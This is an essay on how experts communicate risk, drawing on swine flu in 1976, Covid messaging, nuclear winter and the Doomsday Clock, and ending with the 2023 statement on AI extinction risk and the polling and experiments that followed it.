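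The stated danger grew as the news reached more senior officials. Three days later the CDC's director, David Sencer, wrote a memo that described a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and listed the 1918 death toll among its facts. When the health secretary, David Mathews, asked an official for the probability, the official answered "Unknown." Mathews then wrote to the budget director that, according to projections, the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976".

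That note presented a possibility as a certainty and combined two separate questions, whether a pandemic would come and whether it would be as deadly as the one in 1918. Most of the experts expected something milder. Someone who saw a 2% chance of a pandemic, and a 2% chance that it would be as deadly as in 1918 if it came, would put the chance of another 1918 at 1 in 2,500.

President Gerald Ford heard only that a pandemic was "possible" and its probability "unknown". On 24 March he asked a room of scientists to raise their hands if they favoured going ahead, and all of them did. He then asked for objections and nobody spoke, although one expert later regretted keeping quiet. Russell Alexander, a committee member who had wanted to consider making the vaccine and storing it until more evidence arrived, was not there. Ford then announced that he would ask Congress for $135 million to vaccinate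 "every man, woman, and child in the United States".

Sencer's colleagues thought he had made the strongest case he could. Someone might sincerely describe 20% as a "strong possibility", but few readers would guess that the phrase could mean 2%. "Unknown" was accurate in that nobody could calculate the probability, but it kept Ford from learning his experts' estimates.

Vaccination began on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people in under three months, but the pandemic never came. On 16 December officials suspended the programme because some people had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, after the injection. Early estimates of the risk were about 1 in 105,000 for the syndrome and 1 in 2 million for death, which implies nearly 400 cases and about 20 deaths among 40 million people. CDC's *Guillain-Barré Syndrome and Vaccines* gives a similar figure of one additional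 case per 100,000 people vaccinated.

### What a number might have changed

Ford might have gone ahead in March even if he had been given numerical estimates. Mathews told Neustadt and Fineberg that after a pandemic, no politician could explain to voters that the government had done nothing because the chance was "just two or five percent".

Numerical estimates would have mattered more in July. Ford asked Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, whether anything had changed, and Cooper replied that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. Most specialists thought the odds had been falling every week. Suppose an expert had put the chance of a pandemic at 10% in March, and thought that even if one were coming, there was a 50% chance of seeing no more cases by July. After four quiet months, her estimate should have fallen to about 5%. An "unknown" probability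 can't fall, so Ford had no reason to reconsider. A researcher who tells a legislature that the risk from AI is unknown also gives it no estimate to revise as evidence comes in.

In *Reflections*, the closing chapter of their study, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that experts who give numbers also have to explain them. If one says 2% and another says 20%, somebody will ask why. Sencer and Cooper were proud of having refused to give numbers, and many of the scientists thought precise figures would mislead the public. Neustadt and Fineberg recommend asking experts who won't give numbers what evidence would make them change course, and to what. They think that question could have led the government to manufacture the vaccine at once but wait for a second outbreak before using it.

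Some of the experts did give probabilities anonymously, for an academic study published later that year. In it, Schoenbaum, McNeil and a colleague estimated that an epidemic could cost the country over $6 billion. A $135 million programme that prevented all of that loss would be worth the money at any probability above about 2%, while one that prevented only a third of it would need a probability of nearly 7%. Both thresholds lie within the range that committee members privately held, so their disagreement mattered to the decision. In the study's own, more careful calculation, offering the vaccine to everyone was not the best choice at a 10% probability. A programme for people aged 25 and over made economic sense if more than 59% of them accepted the vaccine, but the actual programme reached roughly 27% of adults.

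Sencer still defended the decision thirty years later. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) argues that when lives are at stake, overreacting is better than underreacting. Sencer and Millar call the decision to start vaccinating "worthy of serious question and debate", but say the government was wise to put protection first. They also say that the CDC deliberately played down the 1918 pandemic, which is hard to reconcile with the memo. On communication, they have moved close to Neustadt and Fineberg's view, and they quote with approval a later government plan that tells officials to make clear what they don't know.

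### Masks

On 29 February 2020 the US surgeon general, Jerome Adams, told Americans on Twitter to stop buying masks. He said they were "NOT effective" at protecting the general public, and that a shortage would endanger health workers. Many people noticed that if masks protected health workers, they should also give the public some protection. On 3 April the CDC reversed the advice and recommended cloth face coverings in public places.

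This was partly honest updating, because evidence had grown during March that people without symptoms were spreading the virus. It was also partly error, because officials had little good evidence about masks in everyday use, but several spoke as if they had evidence that masks didn't work.

It is harder to establish whether anyone adjusted their public statements for effect. Anthony Fauci, who directed the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, said in June that the health community had been worried about running out of masks. Critics took this as an admission that officials had lied to protect supplies. But in a private email that February, later released, Fauci had told a former health secretary that ordinary drugstore masks did little to keep the virus out. His public advice matched what he said privately, which is good evidence that he believed it.

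Adams could have kept the two reasons separate in a message no longer than his own. He could have said that nobody knew how much masks would help the public, that nurses certainly needed them, and that people should leave medical masks in the shops. Nobody would then have had to retract a claim about effectiveness five weeks later.

### The herd immunity threshold

Fauci's own account of another number, the herd immunity threshold, provides a much clearer case of shading. The threshold is the share of people who must be immune before an infection starts to die out. In the simplest model it equals 1 − 1/R₀, where R₀ is the number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. An R₀ of 2.5 gives a threshold of 60%, 3.3 gives 70%, and 6.7 gives 85%.

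Early in the pandemic Fauci, like most experts, put the herd immunity threshold at 60% to 70%. In November 2020 he said 70% to 75%. By mid-December he was telling a Harvard audience that 75% to 80% of Americans should get vaccinated, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Fauci says herd immunity possible by fall, ‘normality’ by end of 2021* (2020). He soon went up to 85%.

Asked about the changes by the *New York Times*, Fauci said he had given 70% to 75% when polls showed that only about half of Americans would take a vaccine (McNeil, *How much herd immunity is enough*, 2020). When newer polls showed that 60% or more would, he thought, "I can nudge this up a bit". According to the article, which Planetizen quotes, he raised his estimate partly because of new science and partly because of his gut feeling that the country was ready to hear what he really thought.

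All three explanations for a changing number apply here. The early range was probably wrong, since other experts told McNeil it was almost certainly too low. The virus was also becoming more transmissible, which justified an update. If a variant spreads 50% more easily, an R₀ of 3.3 becomes about 5 and the herd immunity threshold rises from 70% to 80%. The part of the change that depended on polls was shading, because the public's willingness to take a vaccine doesn't affect how many people must be immune.

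Listeners couldn't tell how much of the rise came from each. If Fauci already believed 80% to 85% in November, he understated the threshold by about ten percentage points, or some 33 million Americans, though he may have believed a lower figure. His motive was sympathetic, since a high target might have discouraged people who were already hesitant, but he offered no evidence that the lower number had persuaded anyone.

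Fauci had an honest alternative, which was to give a range weeks earlier. In the same interview, he put the herd immunity threshold at 70% to 90% and admitted that nobody knew the real figure, Fox News reported. That range gave people more information than the response from the World Health Organization's immunisation director, who declined to revise the old estimate at all and said, "We should say we just don't know", according to Newser's *Fauci moves goal posts on herd immunity*.

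Critics soon used the admission against his other advice. Townhall, a conservative site, reported the interview and then reminded readers that he had once told Americans not to wear masks. There was less reason to believe his mask advice had been sincere after he had described adjusting an estimate to suit his audience.

### The Imperial College report

On 16 March 2020, the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson and his team at Imperial College London published *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020). It became famous for projecting 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States "in the (unlikely) absence" of any controls or spontaneous changes in behaviour.

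Both estimates depend on a condition that the team did not expect to hold. The report's opening summary leaves them out. It mainly compares slowing the epidemic, which might halve deaths but still overwhelm hospitals, with suppressing it through much stricter measures.

The model assumed that 0.9% of infected people would die, with a plausible range of 0.4% to 1.4%. Scaling the British total by that range gives about 230,000 to 790,000 deaths, so even the conditional figure of 510,000 was far less certain than it appeared.

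Some reporters made clear that the estimate of half a million deaths was conditional. BusinessLIVE's *Sobering study on Covid-19 has UK ramping up controls* (2020) reported that it assumed "no mitigating measures at all". Other reporters left this condition out, and many readers remembered the estimate as a prediction. Reason, a libertarian magazine, complained that the frightening numbers got a lot of attention although they were never plausible.

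The confusion returned nine days later, when Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that deaths were now unlikely to exceed 20,000. This estimate assumed the lockdown that Britain had just begun, and the earlier figure of half a million assumed a different policy, but some commentators presented the change as a retreat. The new estimate, which critics welcomed, proved too low. The official count passed 40,000 by June and kept climbing despite lockdowns and vaccines. NDTV's *UK's Covid Lockdown Delay Led To 23,000 Excess Deaths* (2025) puts the total at more than 235,000 by the end of 2023.

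People often say the report caused the British lockdown. The timing fits, since on the day the report came out the government advised people to avoid social contact, and a week later it ordered them to stay at home. Medical Brief cites people involved in the decision who said the study helped change the government's position.

But ministers' advisers had seen the main findings earlier. Teams at Imperial and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine had both told the government's scientific advisory group on 3 March that the existing plan could lead to about 250,000 deaths. Ferguson also emailed a paper to an adviser in the prime minister's office on 10 March, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 22 November 2023* (2023). In those same days, officials were learning that the virus had spread much further than they thought. The Inquiry found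 that scientists had not advised a change by 12 March because they were unaware of this wider spread, the BBC reports.

The estimate of 250,000 deaths was probably more important to ministers than the estimate of 510,000. It was harder to dismiss because it was based on the government carrying out its own plan rather than doing nothing. In her statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, the Inquiry's chair described the advice ministers had by mid-March as "clear and compelling".

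People still dispute whether the advice was right. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* reports that the Inquiry cites modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. UnHerd (2025) objects that the Inquiry relied too much on such models, and cites a review that found lockdowns reduced Covid deaths by only about 3% on average.

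American politicians used the worst-case estimate for longer. On the day the report came out, the White House advised against gatherings of more than ten people, and American newspapers linked the advice to the report. At the end of March, President Donald Trump extended the restrictions and cited the estimate of 2.2 million deaths. He later used that figure as a baseline for success, since any smaller toll could count as lives saved. But state governors made most of the binding decisions, and some had begun closing schools before the report came out, so its separate effect on American policy is impossible to measure.

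### Raising the sense of threat

The British government also took advice on how frightened people should be. In a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), a behavioural scientist described the February 2020 brief as making sure the public recognised the severity of the virus without panicking.

By 22 March, the day before lockdown, SPI-B, the government's behavioural advisory group, was more worried about complacency. Its paper said that "a substantial number of people still do not feel sufficiently personally threatened" and suggested using hard-hitting emotional messages to increase "the perceived level of personal threat". It said the messages should also tell people how to reduce the danger.

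Some members came to regret this. The psychologist Gavin Morgan said that using fear as a means of control was clearly unethical, according to The Trumpet's *Use of fear to control behaviour in Covid crisis was ‘totalitarian’*. The journalist Laura Dodsworth became a leading critic and explains in *The Three Rs of Fear Messaging in a Global Pandemic* why she helped write an academic reply to SPI-B's advisers. Other critics say emergency planners had known for years that frightening people can hinder recovery afterwards.

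Former SPI-B advisers replied in the *BMJ* in 2023 that ministers who tried to scare the public had gone against their advice, which had mostly been about informing and supporting people. One sentence in one paper is weak evidence of a whole strategy, but that sentence did recommend raising perceived threat, and its measure of success was how people felt rather than whether they understood their risk.

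That difference matters because the risk varied so much with age. *Report 9* estimated that the virus would kill 0.03% of infected people in their twenties and 9.3% of those over 80, a rate about 300 times higher. A frightening message could have corrected many older people who wrongly felt safe, but a healthy 25-year-old who felt little personal threat was roughly right. The honest argument for keeping her at home was that she might infect her grandmother. A campaign that made her fear for her own life would have misled her, even if every statement in it was true.

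Messages about danger can also have more effect than intended. In March 2026 the Inquiry concluded that the slogan "stay home, protect the NHS, save lives" had deterred people from seeking help even for heart attacks, according to The Independent's *Government’s ‘stay at home’ messaging may have cost thousands of lives* (2026). Cabinet Office officials had written the slogan without input from health leaders. Some patients avoided hospital because they feared catching the virus there, so the slogan wasn't the only cause.

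### Openness about vaccines

Officials often assume that being frank about a vaccine's drawbacks will reduce uptake. Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues tested this in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (2021), with preregistered experiments on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Participants read either vague, reassuring information about a vaccine or specific information that was favourable or unfavourable.

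The officials were partly right, since specific bad news made people less willing to take the vaccine, but it also increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase acceptance, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. A health agency that withholds bad news may therefore lose trust without getting more people vaccinated.

People were reacting to a single message, and they reported their intentions rather than their behavior. These reactions also don't show what happens when a claim later proves wrong. In the experiment by Batteux and colleagues, the confident official lost more trust than the cautious one when that happened.

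The swine flu programme had run into the same problem outside the laboratory. In October 1976 three elderly people in Pittsburgh died shortly after their injections, and nine states suspended vaccinations. A CDC official explained only afterwards that, among every 100,000 people aged 70 to 74, some 10 to 12 die on any given day, so a few would inevitably die just after an injection. Neustadt and Fineberg found that health officials had foreseen such deaths but made no plans to explain them, because they thought a warning might reduce the number of people willing to be vaccinated. The share who intended to get the injection drifted down from mid-October anyway.

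### Did these episodes reduce trust?

American trust in scientists fell during the Covid pandemic. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of adults with at least a fair amount of confidence that scientists act in the public interest dropped from 87% in April 2020 to 73% in October 2023.

Most of the fall was among Republicans, whose figure dropped from 85% to 61%, while the figure for Democrats dropped from 91% to 86%. Members of both parties had heard the same reversal on masks and could read the same Fauci interview, so those statements alone can't explain why Republicans lost so much more confidence than Democrats.

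The timing also makes it less likely that mask advice was the main cause of the fall in confidence. Confidence was still very high in Pew's April 2020 survey, about three weeks after the CDC changed its advice. Fauci's remarks about mask supplies and herd immunity came later, but no survey isolates the effect of either.

Partisanship and shading partly overlap as explanations, though. Politicians and commentators who wanted to discredit health officials could quote Fauci's own words about nudging the number, and their audience was mostly Republican. Some of the Republican decline may therefore have come from the shading.

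The damage from the 1976 swine flu programme followed a different pattern. Neustadt and Fineberg thought the programme had little net effect on the general public, but doctors, journalists and members of Congress overwhelmingly remembered it as a fiasco. A television science reporter told them the CDC had "lost its innocence" after being almost the last federal agency that journalists considered above suspicion.

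## Did vivid warnings about nuclear war change policy?

Physicists discussed the chance that they might destroy the world long before AI researchers did. Their best-known number comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, based on a conversation with Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime atomic bomb project. In 1942, some of the project's scientists had worried that the heat of an atomic explosion might set off runaway fusion in the air or the sea. According to the passage reproduced in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth was more than about "three in one million". Buck added that "Calculation proved the figures slightly less".

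### A number without a calculation

Nobody has found that calculation. The technical report on the question, LA-602, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller, dates from August 1946, a year after the first nuclear explosion. It compares how fast burning nitrogen would release energy with how fast the hot air would radiate it away. The losses were always larger than the gains, even on assumptions chosen to exaggerate the danger. At the worst temperature, which was far beyond what any bomb of the time could produce in enough air, they were still about 1.6 times as large.

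That 1.6 is a safety margin, not a probability. To convert it to a probability, someone would have to judge how likely the inputs were to be wrong by that much, and the three physicists didn't try. They thought it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread but recommended more work because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced Compton's figure. When Kent asked Hans Bethe, who had led the project's theoretical division, Bethe suggested through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head". Bethe also thought it was much too large. Buck may have misunderstood Compton, though he apparently never corrected her. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* raises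 the question of how much of the interview took place, since many of the quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word.

The figure was still circulating in 1975, when the radiation physicist Horace Dudley cited it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* as a reason for alarm. Bethe replied, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." The Livermore weapons laboratory ran new calculations that assumed far higher reaction rates than anyone had measured, and the burning still died out almost at once (Batzel (1975), in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*).

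Later writers changed the number. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives it as "one in three million", which is nine times smaller than three in a million. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) repeats the smaller figure. The article is about the physicist Max Tegmark, who wants AI companies to calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligent system. He calls this probability the "Compton constant".

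If Compton's figure had come with its calculation, readers could have redone it and spotted the copying error. They could also have seen a more serious problem, that an estimate this small has to allow for mistakes in the analysis itself. If one careful analysis in 10,000 contains a serious error, and one in 20 of those errors hides a real danger, the risk from such errors alone is five in a million, which is above Compton's limit.

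### Nuclear winter

The warnings of the 1980s had far more science behind them. In December 1983, *Science* published a paper on nuclear winter by Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan. They used a model developed to study volcanic eruptions. In the model, smoke from burning cities absorbs sunlight high in the atmosphere, so the ground below becomes dark and cold. After an exchange of several thousand megatons, land temperatures could fall to between −15°C and −25°C.

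The paper called its results "necessarily uncertain" in its abstract. It also said that the threshold for severe effects "may be very low", because in one scenario 100 megatons exploding over cities was enough to cause months of freezing weather. Its strongest claim about people was that cold, darkness and radioactivity could seriously threaten the survivors. A companion paper by biologists said that human extinction "cannot be excluded".

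Sagan had already told the public in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers across the United States. His article appeared on 30 October, almost eight weeks before the paper. About a hundred scientists had examined the work at a private meeting that spring, but an expert who read *Parade* and wanted the caveats had no published paper to consult.

Sagan went furthest in an essay in *Foreign Affairs* that winter. He turned the technical paper's "may be very low" into a rough threshold of 500 to 2,000 strategic warheads, and argued that the superpowers, which then had almost 60,000 nuclear weapons of all kinds, should cut their arsenals below it. The physics didn't support a threshold that definite, because the amount of smoke depends on which targets burn and in what season and weather, as well as on the number of warheads.

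The essay also made extinction central. Sagan counted the people who would never be born and concluded that the stakes were a million times greater than in a war that killed "only" hundreds of millions. By that reckoning, even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction matters as much as the certain deaths of hundreds of millions of people. Sagan therefore didn't need to estimate how likely extinction was, and he gave no estimate. He wrote that apocalyptic predictions require higher standards of evidence than other claims, but it is doubtful that his threshold met them.

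### The reappraisal

The original model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air above land, with no oceans, winds or seasons. The team acknowledged that the sea would keep coasts warmer. In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported results from a three-dimensional model in *Foreign Affairs*. This model included heat from the oceans and rain that washed out some of the smoke. In it, summer temperatures over northern land fell by about 10 to 15°C, compared with more than 30°C in the original.

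Thompson and Schneider concluded that the "global apocalyptic conclusions" of the first studies now had a "vanishingly low level of probability". (This is the same Schneider who described the "double ethical bind" three years later.) They also rejected the idea of a sharp threshold. People began to call the milder result "nuclear autumn", which made it sound almost harmless, even though a few degrees of cooling in the growing season can ruin a rice crop. A large international study in 1985 had found that famine could kill more people than the explosions, with many of the famine deaths in countries that took no part in the war.

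The reappraisal removed the strongest support for the claim that nuclear war could cause extinction, but the predicted catastrophe might still kill billions. Someone who had heard only Sagan's most dramatic claims could easily think the whole theory was wrong. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, says that the follow-up studies weakened the most extreme predictions of freezing but supported the general finding that a superpower war would cool the planet catastrophically.

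Sagan's next public prediction failed. In January 1991, as war began in the Persian Gulf, he and others warned that if Iraq set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming across much of southern Asia. Sagan compared the possible effects to those of the 1815 Tambora eruption, which caused a "year without a summer". Iraqi forces then lit more than 600 wells. The sky over the Gulf went dark at noon and temperatures dropped by several degrees, but little smoke reached the stratosphere and Asia's harvests were safe. Sagan later listed the prediction among his mistakes when he wrote *The Demon-Haunted World*.

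The failed prediction was good evidence that Sagan couldn't predict how high smoke would rise, but weak evidence against nuclear winter, because hundreds of separate oil fires don't burn like a whole city. Smoke from other fires has risen much higher. *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control* (Ingram, 2023) points out that smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 climbed as high as 23 kilometres as the sun heated it, and that some stayed in the stratosphere for more than eight months.

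### Where the science stands

In 2007, several of the original researchers revisited the subject with modern climate models and found that even a war between India and Pakistan could cool the world enough to damage harvests. But in 2018, researchers at Los Alamos, which designs nuclear weapons, found that such a war would probably not cause a global winter. A 2022 study estimated that a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could starve five billion people.

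According to Ross, most studies agree that a large amount of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the planet substantially, and they disagree mainly about whether a nuclear war would put that much there. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly found severe effects, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have mostly doubted them. Ross thinks the laboratories' interest in nuclear weapons helps explain the split, although he accepts that many of the uncertainties they point to are real. Teller, a leading critic in the 1980s, didn't deny that a war might cool the climate, but he called Sagan a "propagandizer" and said that nobody could know whether it would.

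The US Congress asked for an independent assessment. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) traces the effects from weapons to fires, smoke, climate, crops and society, and finds that the uncertainty grows at every step. For example, if the amount of fuel, the share that becomes soot and the share of soot that reaches the stratosphere could each be wrong by a factor of three, the estimate of soot in the stratosphere could be wrong by a factor of 27. The committee made no forecast of its own. It noted that some earlier studies had assumed countries would fire every weapon they had, when about half is more likely. The largest scenario it suggested for future work uses 2,000 warheads.

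According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, committee members at the study's launch urged researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the "realm of possible outcomes". But researchers keep finding more possible harms. In *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer*, Le Page (2026) reports modelling in which such a war damages the ozone layer as much as a larger war between the United States and Russia would.

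The announcement of an October 2026 lecture by Toon, who co-wrote the 1983 paper, says that estimates of deaths in a nuclear war "range from none to Earth's population" (CISAC, *The Science of Nuclear Winter*, 2026). It says deaths from blast and burns are fairly easy to compute, but deaths from environmental changes are not. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

### Did the warnings reach Reagan and Gorbachev?

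On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film in which nuclear war destroys Lawrence, Kansas. President Ronald Reagan had seen it at Camp David on 10 October. He wrote in his diary that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed", and that the United States had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to prevent a nuclear war.

Reagan's diary is good evidence that the film upset him but weak evidence that it changed his policy, because he already wanted a deterrent. Before the film and Sagan's article came out, he had said in an April 1982 radio address that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and in March 1983 he had announced a plan for a missile shield, which he hoped would make nuclear weapons obsolete.

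Reagan's stance toward the Soviet Union seems to have softened in autumn 1983, and in January 1984 he gave a noticeably more conciliatory speech about the country. The political scientist Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal*, attributes the change partly to the television film *The Day After*. She also credits a Pentagon briefing on America's nuclear war plans, which Reagan called "a most sobering experience", and Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that some Soviet officials may have mistaken for preparations for a real attack. All three happened within about six weeks, so nobody can separate their effects with much confidence.

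Nicholas Meyer, the film's director, has said it is a myth that Reagan sent him a telegram crediting the film with a part in an arms control agreement. The film also seems to have had little effect on voters. William Adams and colleagues polled Americans just before and just after the broadcast and found almost no change in attitudes.

Reagan certainly knew about nuclear winter. In a February 1985 interview with the *New York Times*, he said that one volcano had caused a year without a summer and asked what a whole nuclear exchange would do. But his administration used the idea to support its existing policy. A month later, the Defense Department told Congress that nuclear winter strengthened the case for deterrence and for the missile shield. Sagan, by contrast, had concluded from the same science that the superpowers should get rid of most of their weapons.

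The best evidence that the warnings influenced policy comes from the Soviet side. Mikhail Gorbachev said in an interview in 2000 that Russian and American models of nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus to us, to people of honor and morality". Soviet scientists had done their own modelling, and some of them advised him. But he said this more than a decade after the events, and leaders may prefer to remember that they acted out of conscience rather than because money was short.

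Gorbachev had other strong reasons to want arms control. Military spending was a heavy burden on a failing economy, and he needed calmer relations with the West to carry out reforms at home. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, he told Soviet viewers that the accident showed what an abyss nuclear war would open. Ingram says there is "strong evidence" that the idea of nuclear winter influenced both leaders, but cites none.

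The treaties suggest that Sagan's threshold had limited influence. The 1987 agreement eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, but left long-range arsenals alone. The 1991 treaty on long-range weapons allowed each side 6,000 warheads under its counting rules, a combined total at least six times Sagan's threshold. Negotiators who took the threshold seriously would have aimed much lower. The warnings probably gave two leaders who already feared nuclear war another reason to negotiate, but they didn't determine what the leaders agreed to.

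### An experiment on retaliation

Unlike the historical evidence, Ingram's survey has a control group. On 25 January 2023, 3,000 people in the United States and Britain read fictional news reports in which Russia explodes three nuclear weapons in Ukraine, and then said which responses they would support. Half had first spent a minute looking at two graphics about nuclear winter, based on the 2022 famine study. This half was also told that scientists disputed the size of the effect.

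These are the numbers who supported a nuclear strike on Russia:

| Country | Not shown the graphics | Shown the graphics |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 158 of 750 (21.1%) | 131 of 750 (17.5%) |
| Britain | 157 of 750 (20.9%) | 135 of 750 (18.0%) |
| Both | 315 of 1,500 (21.0%) | 266 of 1,500 (17.7%) |

Support was about 3 percentage points lower among those who saw the graphics. If the graphics made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about 2% of the time. Ingram describes the results as statistically significant, but neither country's gap meets the usual 5% threshold on its own. The corresponding chances are about 8% for the United States and 15% for Britain.

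The effect sounds larger in CSER's *Public awareness of ‘nuclear winter’ is too low given current risks* (2023), the announcement from the Cambridge research centre where Ingram worked. It says support was "lower by 16% in the US and 13% in the UK". These are relative falls, but many readers will imagine a drop of 16 percentage points. The counts in the table put the relative falls slightly higher, at about 17% and 14%. The announcement also highlights a 36% fall among Democrats, whose support was 24.6% without the graphics and 15.8% with them. It doesn't mention that the number of supporters among all other Americans rose from 62 to 65, so the whole American effect came from Democrats.

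The experiment compares a warning with no warning, so it can't show whether a more vivid warning would have had a larger effect. It does show that a warning can have some effect even when it includes the fact that scientists disagree. However, participants answered within minutes, and the war was imaginary. Across both groups, fewer than one in five supported retaliation, and a president deciding whether to retaliate would have little time to consult the public.

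### The Doomsday Clock

The most durable nuclear warning, the Doomsday Clock, gives no probability. It first appeared in 1947 on the cover of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by veterans of the bomb project, with its hands at seven minutes to midnight. The artist, Martyl Langsdorf, chose that time because it looked good. The editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, decided when to move the hands until his death in 1973. A board of experts now sets the clock, usually every January, after consulting a second group that includes Nobel laureates. Since 2007 the board has considered climate change and new technologies as well as nuclear weapons.

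The experts who set the Doomsday Clock don't use a formula. The *Bulletin* compares the process to a doctor's diagnosis, in which they consider many symptoms and reach a judgement. It publishes its reasons with each setting, so the clock has a stated basis, unlike Compton's figure. Defenders can also point out that the clock has moved in both directions, and that it stood at 17 minutes to midnight in 1991, after the Cold War ended. It also gets worldwide press coverage for subjects that newspapers often ignore.

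Critics object that the clock measures nothing. Steven Pinker, in *Enlightenment Now*, treats it as a publicity device and quotes Rabinowitch's aim of "scaring men into rationality". The clock didn't move during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, probably the closest the world has come to nuclear war, because the crisis was over before anyone could reset it. *I told you so you damned fools*, an opinion piece in Scoop, says the clock guarantees "a permanent state of terrifying insecurity". Its hands have been within three minutes of midnight since 2015. People who remember only the clock's setting may count each year without a catastrophe as another false alarm, although the board has never said when one will happen.

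The Doomsday Clock also has little room left to signal greater danger. It stood at two minutes to midnight in 2018, 100 seconds in 2020, 90 in 2023 and 89 in 2025, and in January 2026 the board moved it to 85. If someone raises her estimate of the chance of nuclear war this year from 1% to 1.5%, her listeners know how much more worried she is, but they can't work out what a four-second move means.

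## Have stark statements about AI risk changed opinion or policy?

Like the Doomsday Clock, the best-known warning about AI gives no probability. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, from May 2023, is a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

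Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, kept the statement short to unite scientists who might disagree about the most likely dangers and the best remedies, PBS reported. A number would have split them, but someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% can both sign the statement sincerely. So can someone who thinks a terrible pandemic is much more likely than an AI disaster, because the statement is about priorities. But readers can't learn from it how likely the signatories think extinction is.

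The center's preamble says people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter* recounts an interview in which Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had worried only in private. The preamble also mentions creating "common knowledge". Researchers who fear extinction may each keep quiet because they expect their colleagues to find the idea absurd. They no longer have that reason once they have all seen the list of signatories.

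Governments did take up the subject that year. According to *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how to discuss risk in public, people were soon debating existential risk from AI in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament, and in November the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The statement was only partly responsible. When it came out, ChatGPT was six months old, an open letter in March had called for a pause in training the largest models, and the European Union was well advanced with its AI Act.

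### Public opinion after the statement

The polling company YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". On 3 April 2023, before the statement, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). When YouGov asked again on 20 November, 43% of 1,989 adults were. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports 36% for a late 2024 survey with almost the same wording.

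If the statement raised public concern, the increase had disappeared within six months. April was an imperfect baseline because the letter about a pause had just been in the news and may already have worried some people.

Many more people agreed with the statement than worried about the danger. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 70% of 1,001 American voters endorsed its exact wording in July 2023. Respondents could agree that something should be a priority without giving anything up or saying what should rank below it.

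In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that extinction warnings have failed to mobilise the public. In their survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, unemployment and mental health. Web searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the 2023 statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers covered suicides linked to chatbots. Searches reflect curiosity more than belief, and the paper's four authors work for organisations that campaign or advise on such issues. But their conclusion is somewhat more credible because they fear extinction themselves and would not welcome it.

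### Experiments with AI warnings

The 2023 warnings also drew a complaint that they would distract people from harms AI was already causing. *Nature*'s editors wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and wanted serious discussion of "actual risks".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Throughout, participants were much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

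That result covers individual readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it leaves open whether talk of extinction draws funding, expertise and regulators' attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reviews the wider evidence and finds the distraction claim "largely unsupported", since attention to immediate problems has held steady or grown alongside discussion of extinction. (Attention to both could grow even if one held the other back, so this doesn't fully settle the matter.)

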